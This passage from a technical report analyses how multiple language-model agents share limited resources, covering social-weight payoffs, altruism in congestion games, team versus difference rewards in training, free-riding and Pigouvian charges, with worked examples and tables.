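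In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models from 2025 and earlier to name something, such as a city or a colour, that a second copy of the same model would not name. The copies still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for pairs of people. The models often reasoned correctly that they should pick something obscure, but then picked the same obscure thing.

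Here the newer reasoning models usually did better, with fewer matches between copies. The match rate was 39% for GPT-4o and 14% for o4-mini, and 42% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude hardly improved, with 28% for 3.5 Haiku and 26% for Sonnet 4. Matches became rarer when Ballestero and colleagues told a model to write a long list of answers and pick one at random, or when they raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more variable. Neither change brought the models down to the human rate.

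Different models can also make similar decisions. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading decisions and removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between price and true value. The remaining parts were more strongly correlated between pairs of more capable models, whether or not the models came from the same developer. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would provide, because all 21 pairs are drawn from the same seven models.

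In a simulated market, agreement among traders helped as long as their information was right. The price followed the true value more closely when more of the traders were language models. But when every trader read commentary that wrongly called the stock overvalued, the average error rose to five to seven times the baseline. Agreement can help in a market because traders who see an underpriced stock should all buy it. But on a server with limited places, agents that agree on the best choice still collide.

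Capability therefore seems to have two effects. A more capable agent is better at finding something in its input to base a choice on, so agents can spread out when their inputs differ but make similar choices when their inputs are the same. Ezaki and colleagues saw both effects when they switched reasoning on and off. Without reasoning, Sol, Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 ignored the identifier. With reasoning, all three used it to some extent. Sol used it so consistently that its choices were nearly independent with private identifiers and nearly identical with a shared one.

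Capability can also help when agents have a good reason to give way. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents that wanted the same goal had to settle, without discussion, which of them would take it. Five of seven models agreed in the first round in more than 90% of conflicts. Two Llama models did so in only 71% and 61%, and settled 9% and 16% of their conflicts by random draw. But Qwen2.5-VL took longer to finish the work than the Gemma 4 models even though it settled 96% of its conflicts at once, and it got into more than twice as many. Even where agents lost nothing by cooperating, Yadav and colleagues found almost no link between general ability and output.

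Mixing models from different developers might reduce collisions, since Ballestero and colleagues found fewer matching answers between different models than between copies of one. But when Ezaki and colleagues gave the same identifiers to Sol and the Gemini models, the models made the same decision in 91% to 95% of cases, compared with 53% expected by chance. They did not test mixed groups, but a group that combined these models and shared one identifier would probably still tend to make the same decision.

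## How much weight must an agent give to the group?

In the five-agent game, an agent that requests one unit above capacity gains 0.68, while the group as a whole loses 0.6. Mumcu and Yilmaz try to remove this incentive by changing what each agent maximises. Their method, Socially-Weighted Alignment, replaces the agent's own payoff R with a blend:

U = (1 − λ) · R + λ · W/n.

Here W/n is the average payoff in the group, and λ is the *social weight*, a number from 0 to 1. With λ = 0 the agent pursues only its own objective, and with λ = 1 it pursues only the group's average. The method needs no retraining, because a program can apply the formula each time the agent chooses an action.

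### The threshold in the five-agent game

An extra unit above capacity raises R by 0.68 and lowers W/n by 0.6/5, or 0.12. The blend therefore changes by

0.68 · (1 − λ) − 0.12 · λ = 0.68 − 0.8λ.

This is positive when λ is below 0.85 and negative above it, so an agent stops gaining from overload once its social weight reaches 0.85. If overload does more damage, a smaller weight is enough. With β = 3, an extra unit raises R by 0.4 and lowers W/n by 0.4, so the threshold falls to 0.5.

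For n agents, the extra unit changes R by 1 − β/n and W/n by (1 − β)/n. The agent has no reason to add to an overload if

(1 − λ)(1 − β/n) + λ(1 − β)/n ≤ 0.

Multiplying by n and collecting terms gives n − β − λ(n − 1) ≤ 0, so the threshold is

λ* = (n − β)/(n − 1).

Because the payoffs are linear, an agent's requests change abruptly at a threshold weight. An agent with a weight of 0.84 still gains from every extra unit, so it requests as much as it can, as a selfish agent would. Above 0.85, it stops once total requests reach capacity, since an extra unit below capacity benefits both the agent and the group. The weight doesn't determine how the agents divide that capacity. Four units each is an equilibrium, but so is eight units for one agent and three for each of the others.

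### Average or total welfare

The threshold rises with the size of the group. The largest share that an agent's own payoff can have is 1 minus the threshold, or (β − 1)/(n − 1). With 100 agents and β = 1.6, that is 0.6%. So a large system would seem to need agents with almost no interest in their own tasks.

Most of this effect comes from using average welfare. Dividing W by n gives each other agent's payoff a weight of λ/n, which shrinks as the group grows if λ stays the same. If the agent instead applies a weight α to total welfare, maximising (1 − α)R + αW, the same steps give a threshold of (n − β)/(β(n − 1)). The table compares the two thresholds for β = 1.6.

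| Agents | Threshold with average welfare (λ) | Threshold with total welfare (α) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.850 | 0.531 |
| 10 | 0.933 | 0.583 |
| 100 | 0.994 | 0.621 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.625 |

The second column of thresholds shows how much weight the agent must give the others' losses relative to its own gain. In the group of five, the agent gains 0.68 and the other four lose a total of 1.28, so that weight is 53% (0.68/1.28). In a very large group, the agent gains almost 1 and the others lose a total of almost 1.6, so the weight levels off at 62.5% (1/1.6).

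If an operator adds a sixth agent, a weight of 0.85 on the average is no longer enough, because the threshold rises to 0.88. A weight of 0.625 on the total is enough for any number of agents, as long as β stays the same.

### What the five-model experiment tests

Mumcu and Yilmaz ran the five-agent game on each of five small language models, including Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Each run lasted 20 steps, and the weight λ ranged from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.1. With β = 1.6, overload was frequent at low weights and dropped sharply near 0.85. For some models, overload fell gradually at intermediate weights, while for others it persisted almost until the threshold. Welfare rose most over the same range, so overload did not drop simply because the agents left capacity idle.

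The researchers then repeated the test on Phi-3.5-mini with β = 3. Overload persisted at weights below 0.5 and disappeared at 0.5 or above, as the theorem predicts.

These results are weaker evidence about language models than they seem. At each step the model proposes several possible requests, a formula scores them, and a program picks the one with the highest score. The weight λ appears only in the formula, so the model never has to trade its own payoff against the group's. The experiment shows that the selection rule works even when a small model supplies imperfect candidates, but it doesn't test what a model would do if its prompt told it to give the group 85% of the weight.

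The formula also differs from the one in the theorem. It scores a request x as

(1 − λ) · x/x_max + λ · Ŵ/C,

where x_max is the largest request allowed and Ŵ is the welfare the program predicts. (The paper gives C as an example of the reference value that Ŵ is divided by.) The private part, x/x_max, leaves out the agent's own share of the damage. The paper does not derive a threshold for this score, but we can. Above capacity, an extra unit raises the first term by (1 − λ)/x_max and lowers the second by λ(β − 1)/C. These balance at

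λ = 1/(1 + x_max(β − 1)/C).

The paper does not state x_max either, so the table shows several possible values, with C = 20.

| Largest request allowed | Threshold at β = 1.6 | Threshold at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 5.88 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| *Theorem* | *0.85* | *0.50* |

The implemented score matches the theorem only if the cap x_max equals C/(n − β), which is 5.88 for β = 1.6 and 10 for β = 3, so no single cap gives both thresholds. Steps of 0.1 in λ are too coarse to separate some of these cases, which may be why the results look so close to the prediction.

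The number of agents doesn't appear in the implemented threshold, and every run had five agents. The experiment therefore supports the idea that worse damage lowers the weight required, but it doesn't test the effect of group size.

Another weakness of the score is that the program limits the group term to values between 0 and 1, so a negative prediction counts as zero. With β = 3, predicted welfare is zero or less whenever an agent expects the other four to request 30 units or more. Every candidate request then gets a group score of zero, and at any weight below 1 the program picks the largest one. If the cap on requests is high enough for this to happen, the agents could stay in a severe overload that the weight was meant to prevent.

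A language model that weighs the two goals itself may not keep the weight constant. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) infers from models' written reasoning, and from tests in which one player breaks a cooperative pattern, how much weight they give to total welfare. It describes this weight as a product of three factors:

- The first is lower when the model doesn't know how many players there are.
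- The second shrinks in proportion to the number of rounds left.
- The third drops to almost nothing as soon as another player stops cooperating.

If this weight worked like α in the five-agent game, a weight that started at 1 would fall below the threshold of 0.53 shortly before the halfway point, even if every agent had cooperated until then. A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what drives its choices, so the equation is better evidence that the weight varies than of its exact size.

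### When concern for others makes things worse

In the five-agent game, a higher social weight never does harm. Research on *altruism in congestion games*, where players give some weight to everyone's costs, shows that it can do harm in other games.

The earliest of these results, from *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing* (Chen and Kempe, 2008), applies to traffic made up of very many drivers, each too small to affect congestion alone. If every driver gives a weight of at least α to the delay they cause others, the price of anarchy is at most 1/α on any road network, so a weight of 0.5 guarantees that total delay is at most twice the minimum.

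The answer changes when there are fewer users and each one has a noticeable effect. *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games* (Milchtaich, 2021) gives an example with two agents and four resources. Each agent needs either resource 1 alone or any two of resources 2, 3 and 4. With t users, the cost to each user is t + 9 on resource 1, t + 2.5 on resource 2, and 2t + 1 on resources 3 and 4. Suppose the first agent starts on resource 1 and the second on resources 3 and 4.

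| Step | First agent's cost | Second agent's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| First agent moves to 2 and 3 | 8.5 | 8 | 16.5 |
| Second agent moves from 3 to 2 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |

A selfish first agent moves because this lowers its own cost by 1.5. The second agent then lowers its cost by 0.5 by switching from resource 3 to resource 2, and the pair reaches the lowest possible total cost. But the first agent's move raises the second agent's cost by 2. If the first agent gives the second agent's cost a weight of 0.75 or more relative to its own, it stays. The second agent then has no better option and also stays, so the total remains at 16. The price of anarchy is 1 for weights below 0.75 and 16/15 for weights of 0.75 or more.

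Concern for others has the opposite effect in a simpler case. Two agents choose between server A, where each waits one minute per user, and server B, which always takes 2.5 minutes. If both use A, they wait 2 minutes each, or 4 in total. If one moves to B, the total falls to 3.5. A selfish agent won't move, because it would lose half a minute. But the move would save the other agent a minute, so an agent with a weight above 0.5 does move.

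The two examples differ in how the agents can get from a bad outcome to a better one. On the two servers, one move is enough, and an agent that cares about the total makes it. With the four resources, the agents need two moves, and the first raises the total, so an agent that judges each move by its immediate effect on the group won't make it. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014) explain the general pattern similarly in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*. Altruistic players worry about how a move affects others, so more situations are stable, including some bad ones.

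Their paper collects bounds for three kinds of game in which delay grows linearly with use. Every player gives total cost the same weight, α.

| Kind of game | Price of anarchy | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each player picks one of the same set of resources | 4/(3 + α) | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| Each player picks a combination of resources | (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) | 2.50 | 2.80 | 3.00 |
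| Very many tiny players | 4/(3 + 2α − α²) | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1.00 |

It matters to an operator whether agents each choose one server or have jobs that need several resources at once, such as a processor, a database and a network link. In the second case, the system's cost can be three times the minimum even when agents give full weight to the group.

These numbers describe the worst game of each kind, which may be a different game at each weight, so they don't show that a particular system will get worse as the weight rises. Chen and colleagues prove that when players pick combinations of resources, the cost of the best equilibrium is at most 2/(1 + α) times the minimum. This factor falls from 2 to 1 as the weight α rises from 0 to 1. In the four-resource example, the lowest-cost arrangement is an equilibrium at every weight, so agents that start there will stay. An operator who can assign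 the starting positions can therefore avoid the problem.

*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) studies how much of the group's welfare must be added to each player's payoff before a best outcome becomes an equilibrium. In the five-agent game, the amount is 0.68/0.6, or about 1.13 times W. In Milchtaich's example it is zero, because the best outcome is already an equilibrium for selfish agents. The measure would therefore not detect the bad equilibrium that appears at a weight of 0.75.

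Users who split a fixed fee can do much worse. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) describes a choice between two facilities, each with a fixed cost that its users divide equally. Suppose five users have a weight of 0.5, and one facility costs 1 while the other costs 10. If all five use the expensive one, each pays 2. A user who leaves for the cheap one saves 1, but the other four now pay 2.50 each, so the total rises from 10 to 11. At a weight of 0.5, the user's saving of 1 and the rise of 1 in the total cancel out, so nobody has a reason to leave. Selfish users would leave because they would count only the saving. For n users with weight α, the price of anarchy is n/(1 − α), which grows without limit as α approaches 1.

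Concern for others also doesn't solve the coordination problem in which each agent has to pick a different server. Chen and colleagues examine m players who each choose one of m machines at random, where the delay on a machine equals its number of users. The expected total delay is 2m − 1, compared with m when each player uses a different machine. With five players, the totals are 9 and 5. Random choice remains an equilibrium at every level of altruism, because no player can reduce the expected total by settling on one machine while the others keep choosing at random.

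Agents with a social weight may also never stop changing their choices. Hoefer and Skopalik show in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* that such games often have no equilibrium in which every agent sticks to one choice. If each delay is a straight-line function of use, an equilibrium does exist, and agents who take turns improving their position will reach one. But the delay on a real server often climbs steeply near capacity, so this result may not apply to heavily loaded servers, where it matters most.

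Milchtaich proves that if agents can divide their work among several resources in any proportion and costs are linear, raising everyone's weight lowers the total cost at equilibrium or leaves it unchanged. A social weight is therefore safer for agents that choose how much traffic to send to each server than for agents that must commit a whole job to one combination of resources.

### Errors in the estimate of welfare

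To calculate W, an agent has to know what the others will request. In the experiment by Mumcu and Yilmaz, the program estimates the average request, μ, from earlier steps:

new μ = (1 − a) · old μ + a · (last step's average request),

where a sets how quickly the estimate follows recent behaviour. Mumcu and Yilmaz warn that a noisy or delayed estimate may weaken the effect of the social weight. Their equations allow us to work out how much.

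An agent above the threshold requests the capacity it thinks is left, 20 − 4μ. If μ is 4, each agent requests 4 and the load is exactly 20. If all five underestimate the average slightly, at 3.9, each requests 4.4 and the load is 22. If they estimate 3, each requests 8 (if the cap allows it) and the load is 40. A higher weight wouldn't help, since even agents with λ = 1 would make the same mistake.

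Whether the agents recover depends on a. As long as no request reaches its upper or lower limit, each step multiplies the error in μ by 1 − 5a. With a = 0.2, the error vanishes after one step. With a = 0.3, it changes sign and halves at each step. With a above 0.4, it grows, and the group swings between too much load and too little, much as the agents in the two-server experiments did when they all reacted to the same load report. For n agents, the error grows when a is above 2/n, so 100 agents would have to adjust their estimates slowly (a below 0.02) or use different estimates.

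Mumcu and Yilmaz suggest an optional safety margin, so that agents aim for a load somewhat below capacity. In the five-agent game, a margin of 2 units would absorb the underestimate of 0.1 but would leave a tenth of the capacity idle when the estimates are right.

### Unequal agents

The theorem treats all agents as identical. Mumcu and Yilmaz expect that unequal agents will need different weights, and suggest higher ones for agents with a large impact on the shared system, such as those that can write to a database.

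Suppose we extend the model so that one of the five agents places 2 units of load on the resource for every unit of benefit, while damage is still shared equally and β is 1.6. Above capacity, an extra unit of benefit causes 3.2 units of damage, of which the agent bears 0.64. Its own payoff rises by only 0.36 and average welfare falls by 0.44, so a weight of 0.45 on the group is enough to stop the agent from adding more load. This agent needs less weight than the others because it bears more damage for each unit of benefit it gains.

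An agent must give the group more weight if it bears none of the harm from overload. An extra unit then raises its payoff by 1 and lowers average welfare by 0.12, and the threshold weight rises from 0.85 to 0.89. An operator setting individual weights should therefore consider both how much harm an agent can do and how much of that harm falls on others.

Agents can also learn unequal responsibilities during training. *Who Bears the Burden?* (2026) tests this on seven agents that collect a common resource under a limit on a shared cost. Each agent's reward includes a charge for part of that cost. The agents' combined return was 42.73 when the charge was divided equally and 50.27, about 18% higher, when the system learned how to divide it. But the shared cost was 33 to 37, far below the limit of 68. The improvement came from using an allowance that equal charges had left unused, so the test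 provides little evidence about whether learned shares would prevent overload when the limit is tight.

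## Can agents be trained on a reward that serves the system?

In the experiment by Mumcu and Yilmaz, a program weighed the group's welfare each time an agent chose, and the language model itself stayed the same. Training changes the model. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries out actions, and a training program gives each result a number called the reward. The program then adjusts the model so that actions with above-average rewards become more likely. Whoever designs the reward therefore sets the agent's objective. Three designs matter most here:

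- An *individual reward* gives each agent its own payoff, R.
- A *team reward* gives every agent the welfare of the whole system, W.
- A *difference reward* gives each agent W minus what W would be without that agent.

### Three rewards for the same request

In the five-agent game (capacity 20, with 1.6 of shared damage per excess unit), suppose four agents request 16 units in total. Without the fifth agent, W would be 16, so the fifth agent's difference reward is W − 16.

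| Fifth agent's request | Load X | Individual reward | Team reward | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 2.00 | 18.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 20 | 4.00 | 20.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 21 | 4.68 | 19.4 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 22 | 5.36 | 18.8 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 24 | 6.72 | 17.6 | 1.6 |

If the agent asks for 6 units instead of 4, its individual reward rises from 4 to 5.36, while W falls from 20 to 18.8 and the difference reward falls from 4 to 2.8. An agent trained on the individual reward would therefore learn to ask for more, while one trained on W or the difference reward would learn to stop at 4.

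The difference reward also equals the agent's own payoff minus the harm it does to the others. With a request of 6, the agent earns 5.36 and the other four lose 0.64 each, or 2.56 together, which leaves 2.8. (A charge for that harm would give the same incentive at run time, without training.)

The team reward and the difference reward rank the agent's choices in the same order because the subtracted 16 doesn't depend on what the agent does. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* gives the general rule that subtracting any term the agent can't affect preserves the ranking. The two rewards differ in how easily an agent can learn from them.

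### Ranking choices correctly and detecting one's own effect

In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) say that a reward should be both *factored* and *learnable*. A reward is factored if W rises whenever an agent raises its own reward while the others' behaviour stays fixed. It is learnable if the agent can detect its own effect on the reward. They measure learnability as the ratio of the change in reward when the agent's own behaviour varies to the change when everyone else's behaviour varies.

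Individual rewards can fail to meet the first demand even when they add up to W. In Wolpert and Tumer's example of rush-hour traffic, total travel time is the sum of the drivers' own times, but the road jams when each driver minimises their own time.

The team reward is factored by definition, but it becomes noisier as the number of agents grows. Suppose that during training each agent's request varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. As long as the load stays below capacity, W is the sum of the requests. In a group of five, the other four agents' requests make W vary with a standard deviation of √4 = 2. In a group of 101, the other 100 make it vary with a standard deviation of √100 = 10. In both groups, one extra unit requested by the agent itself raises W by only 1. The number of trials needed to detect an effect grows with the square of the noise, so the larger group needs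 about 25 times as many.

Under the same conditions, the difference reward equals the agent's own request, and the other agents add no noise to it. If the others have already filled the capacity, the reward for a request of 4 is −2.4. The reward for that request always lies between −2.4 and 4, however many agents there are.

Near the limit, however, the difference reward can be noisier than W. When the agent requests 4 and the others request between 16 and 20, each further unit from them lowers the difference reward by 1.6 but W by only 0.6. Some dependence on the others is unavoidable, because their load determines whether the agent's last unit helps or harms. Wolpert and Tumer show that a reward generally can't meet both demands perfectly. In their example, W is the product of two agents' numbers. Raising one number increases W if the other is positive and decreases W if it is negative,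 and a reward that depends on only one of the numbers can't reflect that difference.

### Difference rewards in El Farol and in data networks

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, compared the three rewards in a version of the El Farol problem. Each week, 168 agents choose one of seven nights to visit the bar. A night with x visitors adds

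x · e^(−x/6)

to welfare. This is highest at six visitors, where it is about 2.2, and close to zero on a very crowded night. There are four times as many agents as the seven nights can serve well. Each agent estimates the reward for each night from its own past visits and tends to choose the night with the highest estimate.

The individual reward was an equal share of the night's value. This share is always larger on a less crowded night, so the agents spread out evenly, with about 24 on each night, and every night was overcrowded. In a typical run, welfare after 2,000 weeks was 3.25 with the individual reward, 6.01 with the team reward and 13.05 with the difference reward.

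With the difference reward, six nights had six visitors each and the other 132 agents all went on the seventh. They stayed there because switching would have lowered their reward. A seventh visitor on a good night would reduce that night's value from 2.21 to 2.18 and so earn about −0.03, whereas each agent on the overcrowded night earns about zero, because one visitor more or less changes almost nothing there. Total welfare is close to its maximum, but only 36 of the 168 agents have a pleasant evening, because the reward doesn't account for how welfare is distributed.

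The team reward eventually led to the same optimum, but it took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long. When only one night counted towards welfare, it took 1,250 weeks, five times as long.

*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox (2011)* applies a difference reward to routers, the machines that pass data packets through a network. A conventional router sends packets along the path that appears to have the lowest cost at current loads. In one small network with light traffic, adding a link raised the conventional routers' average cost per packet from 6.35 to 8.35, because too many packets took the new route. With the difference reward, the cost fell to 5.93. Across eight combinations of traffic and cost formula, the new link raised costs in seven for the conventional routers and in two for those using the difference reward.

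However, in half of those routers' decisions, an algorithm with full knowledge of all loads calculated the reward exactly, as a stand-in for a better learning method. The paper acknowledges that such an algorithm would be very difficult to run in practice. The result therefore supports the choice of reward more than it shows that simple routers could learn from that reward.

### Free-riding and lazy agents

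People who share the proceeds of their work have a reason to leave the work to others. Holmstrom (1982) analysed this *free-riding* in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. His central theorem, as Rasmusen (1987) states it, is that no contract that divides all of a team's output among its members can lead them to choose efficient effort.

Suppose five partners produce an output equal to the sum of their efforts, and an effort of e costs a partner e²/2. The group does best when each chooses e = 1, which leaves a surplus of 2.5 after costs. If the partners split the output equally, each maximises e/5 − e²/2 and chooses e = 0.2, which leaves a surplus of only 0.9.

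Border's version of the proof, in *Moral hazard in teams*, explains why a cleverer split doesn't help. At the efficient point, the last unit of output is worth what it costs one partner to produce. To stop every partner from withholding that unit, each must lose a full unit of pay when output falls by one. Five partners would then lose five units in total, but if their pay always adds up to the output, their combined pay can fall by only one unit.

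The individual rewards in the five-agent game have the same flaw, since they add up exactly to W. Holmstrom's solution is a principal, an outside party who can run a scheme in which total pay doesn't have to equal output. A training program can do the same. When W is 20, it can give a team reward of 20 to each of the five agents, or 100 in total, and nobody has to supply the other 80. Holmstrom's theorem is therefore no obstacle to team rewards in training. The problem would return if each agent received only a fifth of W and was also penalized for its own effort, such as the number of tokens it wrote.

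Agents with a full team reward can still end up idle, but for a different reason. *Credit assignment* means working out how much each agent or action contributed to a result. Training on a team reward skips this step, so when the team succeeds, it also reinforces whatever an idle member was doing. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, prove that a shared reward still updates each agent in the right direction on average. But each agent's update also includes noise from all the others, so it takes many runs for the errors to cancel out.

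A shared reward can also leave some agents idle. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) calls this the "lazy agent" problem and gives the example of two football players rewarded for each goal their team scores. If one becomes the better scorer, the team does worse on average when the other shoots, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and never improves. In simple two-player maze tasks, a single controller for both players often learned to use one and leave the other idle. Sunehag and colleagues got much better results when the program learned to split the team's expected reward into one part per agent.

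The problem has reappeared in language models. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning (2025)* studies a pair of agents in which one plans and the other reasons. Joint training led the reasoning agent to contribute far less than the planner, often producing blank output and leaving the work to its partner. A prompt discouraging trivial answers raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, and the reasoning agent's influence remained lower than before training.

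### Language models that train together

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) tests a pure team reward on a larger scale. One copy of a 120-billion-parameter model acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists, all copies of the same model. They share files and a message board. The program adds up all the rewards in a run and assigns the same credit to every token that any agent wrote, without estimating each agent's contribution.

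Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. On a test of advanced mathematical proofs, the trained model scored 23.8% alone and 39.0% with eight specialists. On two of the three programming tests, the group did worse than the single agent. A single agent with the same number of tokens achieved about four fifths of the gain, so much of the gain came from writing more text.

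This shows that a team reward can work for nine agents, but training took a lot of data. Each update used between 200 and 900 groups of 16 runs, and Zarov and colleagues doubt that the method alone would scale to hundreds of agents. They did not compare the team reward with individual credit.

Smaller experiments do make that comparison. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained pairs of agents in which a Thinker writes the reasoning and a Solver gives the answer. The Thinker receives a difference reward, which is the pair's result minus the result when the Solver works alone. The Solver doesn't receive a difference reward because there would be no answer without the Solver. Its reward combines the pair's result with its own. The table shows accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems.

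| Model | MATH500, shared reward | MATH500, individual credit | AMC23, shared reward | AMC23, individual credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

The gains on MATH500 are small but consistent. The differences on AMC23 are larger, but each problem on that test is worth 2.5 points. When trained with a different algorithm, OLMo 3 7B scored lower on MATH500 with individual credit (84.4%) than with the shared reward (87.0%). Individual credit also required extra computation because the Solver had to answer each problem alone too.

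Removing an agent changes what the others read, so the result partly measures how they cope with a missing message. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces one message with alternatives from the same agent, lets the rest of the team finish each time, and compares the results. With two agents, this method averaged 82.8% accuracy on MATH500 over five training runs, compared with 74.5% for a shared reward.

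It's less clear that the method works for long chains of agents. Chen and colleagues checked whether the first agent's alternative messages ranked in the same order in two halves of the data. The rank correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. In the ten-agent chain, the first agent's choice of message barely affected the final answer, so there was almost no credit to assign.

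Ben-Gal and Tong trained nine agents on school mathematics. A program picks one agent's answer, and only that answer earns a reward. Giving the reward only to the chosen agent biases training, because each agent learns to win the selection even at the others' expense. The bias equals the reward the agent takes from its competitors, so the bias is an externality in training. Each agent learned faster when credited for its own contribution than when the reward was shared, and could be trained at twice the learning rate (the size of each update). They also prove that such credit doesn't change the average direction of learning, so it can help only by reducing noise.

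*Stronger-MAS (2025)* combines the two approaches by adding a multiple of the team reward to a reward for each role:

reward = α · team reward + role reward.

When one agent writes a program and another tests it, the team reward is the share of reference tests that the program passes. The tester's own reward depends on whether its tests accept a correct program. These rewards rarely conflict, but when they do, α must be large enough that the team's loss outweighs the agent's own gain, as in the five-agent game.

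### Little evidence on limited resources

None of these comparisons between shared and individual credit involves a limited shared resource. The agents solve mathematics problems together, and one agent's work doesn't use up anything another needs. The groups in the *Avalon-M1* experiment did have a time limit, but having more agents at work didn't use up the time any faster.

After training, Zarov and colleagues also tested their model in a fishing game. The agents requested 1.00 to 1.06 times the sustainable quota, and the stock never collapsed. This result is little evidence of the team reward's effect, because the agents already had the quota figure and behaved much the same at every training stage the researchers tested.

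In other games, cooperation declined. In a *stag hunt*, eight agents each choose between a small, safe payoff and a larger one that requires at least six of them to take part. The share taking part fell from 98% early in training to 56% at the end. In a game about paying into a common fund, contributions peaked at 81% of what the agents had, dropped to 31% and ended at about half. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%. Training on a team's results therefore doesn't reliably produce agents that help a group in new situations. No comparison run used individual rewards, so the decline may have come from something else in the training.

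*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies (2026)* comes closer to studying a shared resource. It measures how long apple patches survive in Commons Harvest, a game where apples grow back only if agents leave some on the patch.

More work exists on agents with individual budgets. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints (2026)* compares eleven rewards for a single agent with a spending limit. Agents trained with penalties for overspending were much better at finishing their tasks within budget than agents rewarded only for success. *Controlling Performance and Budget of a Centralized Multi-agent LLM System (2025)* multiplies a reward for accuracy by a reward for keeping each query within a cost budget. These rewards don't cover a shared limit, where the amount an agent can safely use depends on what the others request. But an operator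 who controls all the agents could divide the capacity into individual budgets and use these rewards to train the agents to stay within them.

### The cost of calculating welfare without one agent

When the formula for welfare is known, a difference reward can be very cheap. In the five-agent game, a program needs only the load X and the agent's own request x:

difference reward = W(X) − W(X − x).

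In the El Farol experiment, each agent needed to know only the attendance on its own night, whereas the team reward required the attendance on all seven nights.

This calculation assumes that the other agents would have behaved the same way without the agent's actions. Wolpert and colleagues make that assumption deliberately, deleting the agent's actions from the record and recalculating welfare without working out how everyone else would have reacted. On a real server, an overload makes other agents resend their failed requests, which adds to the load. If the program deletes the original request but keeps the retries it caused, it underestimates the harm. The routing experiment used an even rougher approximation, which deleted all traffic to the same destination and ignored effects on later periods. Each router could calculate its own part of the result from local data and pass it on.

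A more accurate method is to run the system again without the agent. Doing this for every agent in a group of 100 would take 101 runs instead of one. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces (2026)* notes that re-running from each message takes more computation as conversations get longer. Chen and colleagues reduce the computation by repeating only what comes after the replaced message. For two agents, their method generates 10 messages per problem, compared with 16 for eight full runs.

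Nobody can re-run a live service in this way. Chen and colleagues guarantee correct credit only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next, or if the program can resample any random part from the right distribution. Other customers' requests usually meet neither condition. *Same Luck, Different Choice (2026)* reduces noise by keeping random events the same in both versions of a run, but this requires tools that always give the same answer or whose answers the program has stored. The data may also be unavailable, because an operator sees only its own agents' requests, and the provider sees the whole load but not what each request was worth to the customer who sent it.

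A developer can avoid most of these problems by training agents in a simulator, where W is known and runs are repeatable. But the agents then learn what suits the simulated system. An agent that has always trained with four others requesting a total of 16 units may learn to request 4, which is too much once a sixth agent joins. To prepare agents for such changes, the developer would have to vary the capacity and the number of agents during training, and give the agents current figures for both once they are deployed.

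## Do penalties and prices for the harm done to others work?

A provider usually can't retrain its customers' agents, but it can change what their requests cost. A *Pigouvian charge*, which takes its name from Pigou, equals the harm that an action does to others. In the five-agent game, one more unit above capacity does 1.6 of damage, of which the other four agents bear

β(n − 1)/n = 1.6 × 4/5 = 1.28.

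If the agent that requests the unit has to pay 1.28, its private gain of 0.68 becomes a loss of 0.6, which equals the change in welfare. Units below capacity harm nobody and carry no charge, so the agents fill the 20 units and stop, and nobody pays anything. The charge hardly depends on the size of the group. It is 1.58 with 100 agents and never exceeds 1.6.

Any charge above 0.68 would stop the overload. At 0.50, an agent would still gain 0.18 from each extra unit, so every agent would keep making the largest request it could. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the general point that a tax set below the harm leaves part of the externality unpriced. Because payoffs in this game are linear, a charge below 0.68 would not reduce the overload at all.

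The exact size of the charge matters when some agents need the resource more than others. Suppose one agent has an urgent job and earns 2 from each unit instead of 1. An extra unit above capacity then raises welfare by 2 − 1.6 = 0.4. With a charge of 1.28, the agent gains 2 − 0.32 − 1.28 = 0.4, so it takes the unit. A charge of 2 would deter the agent from taking the unit, and a cap of four units would forbid it.

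### Two roads and a toll

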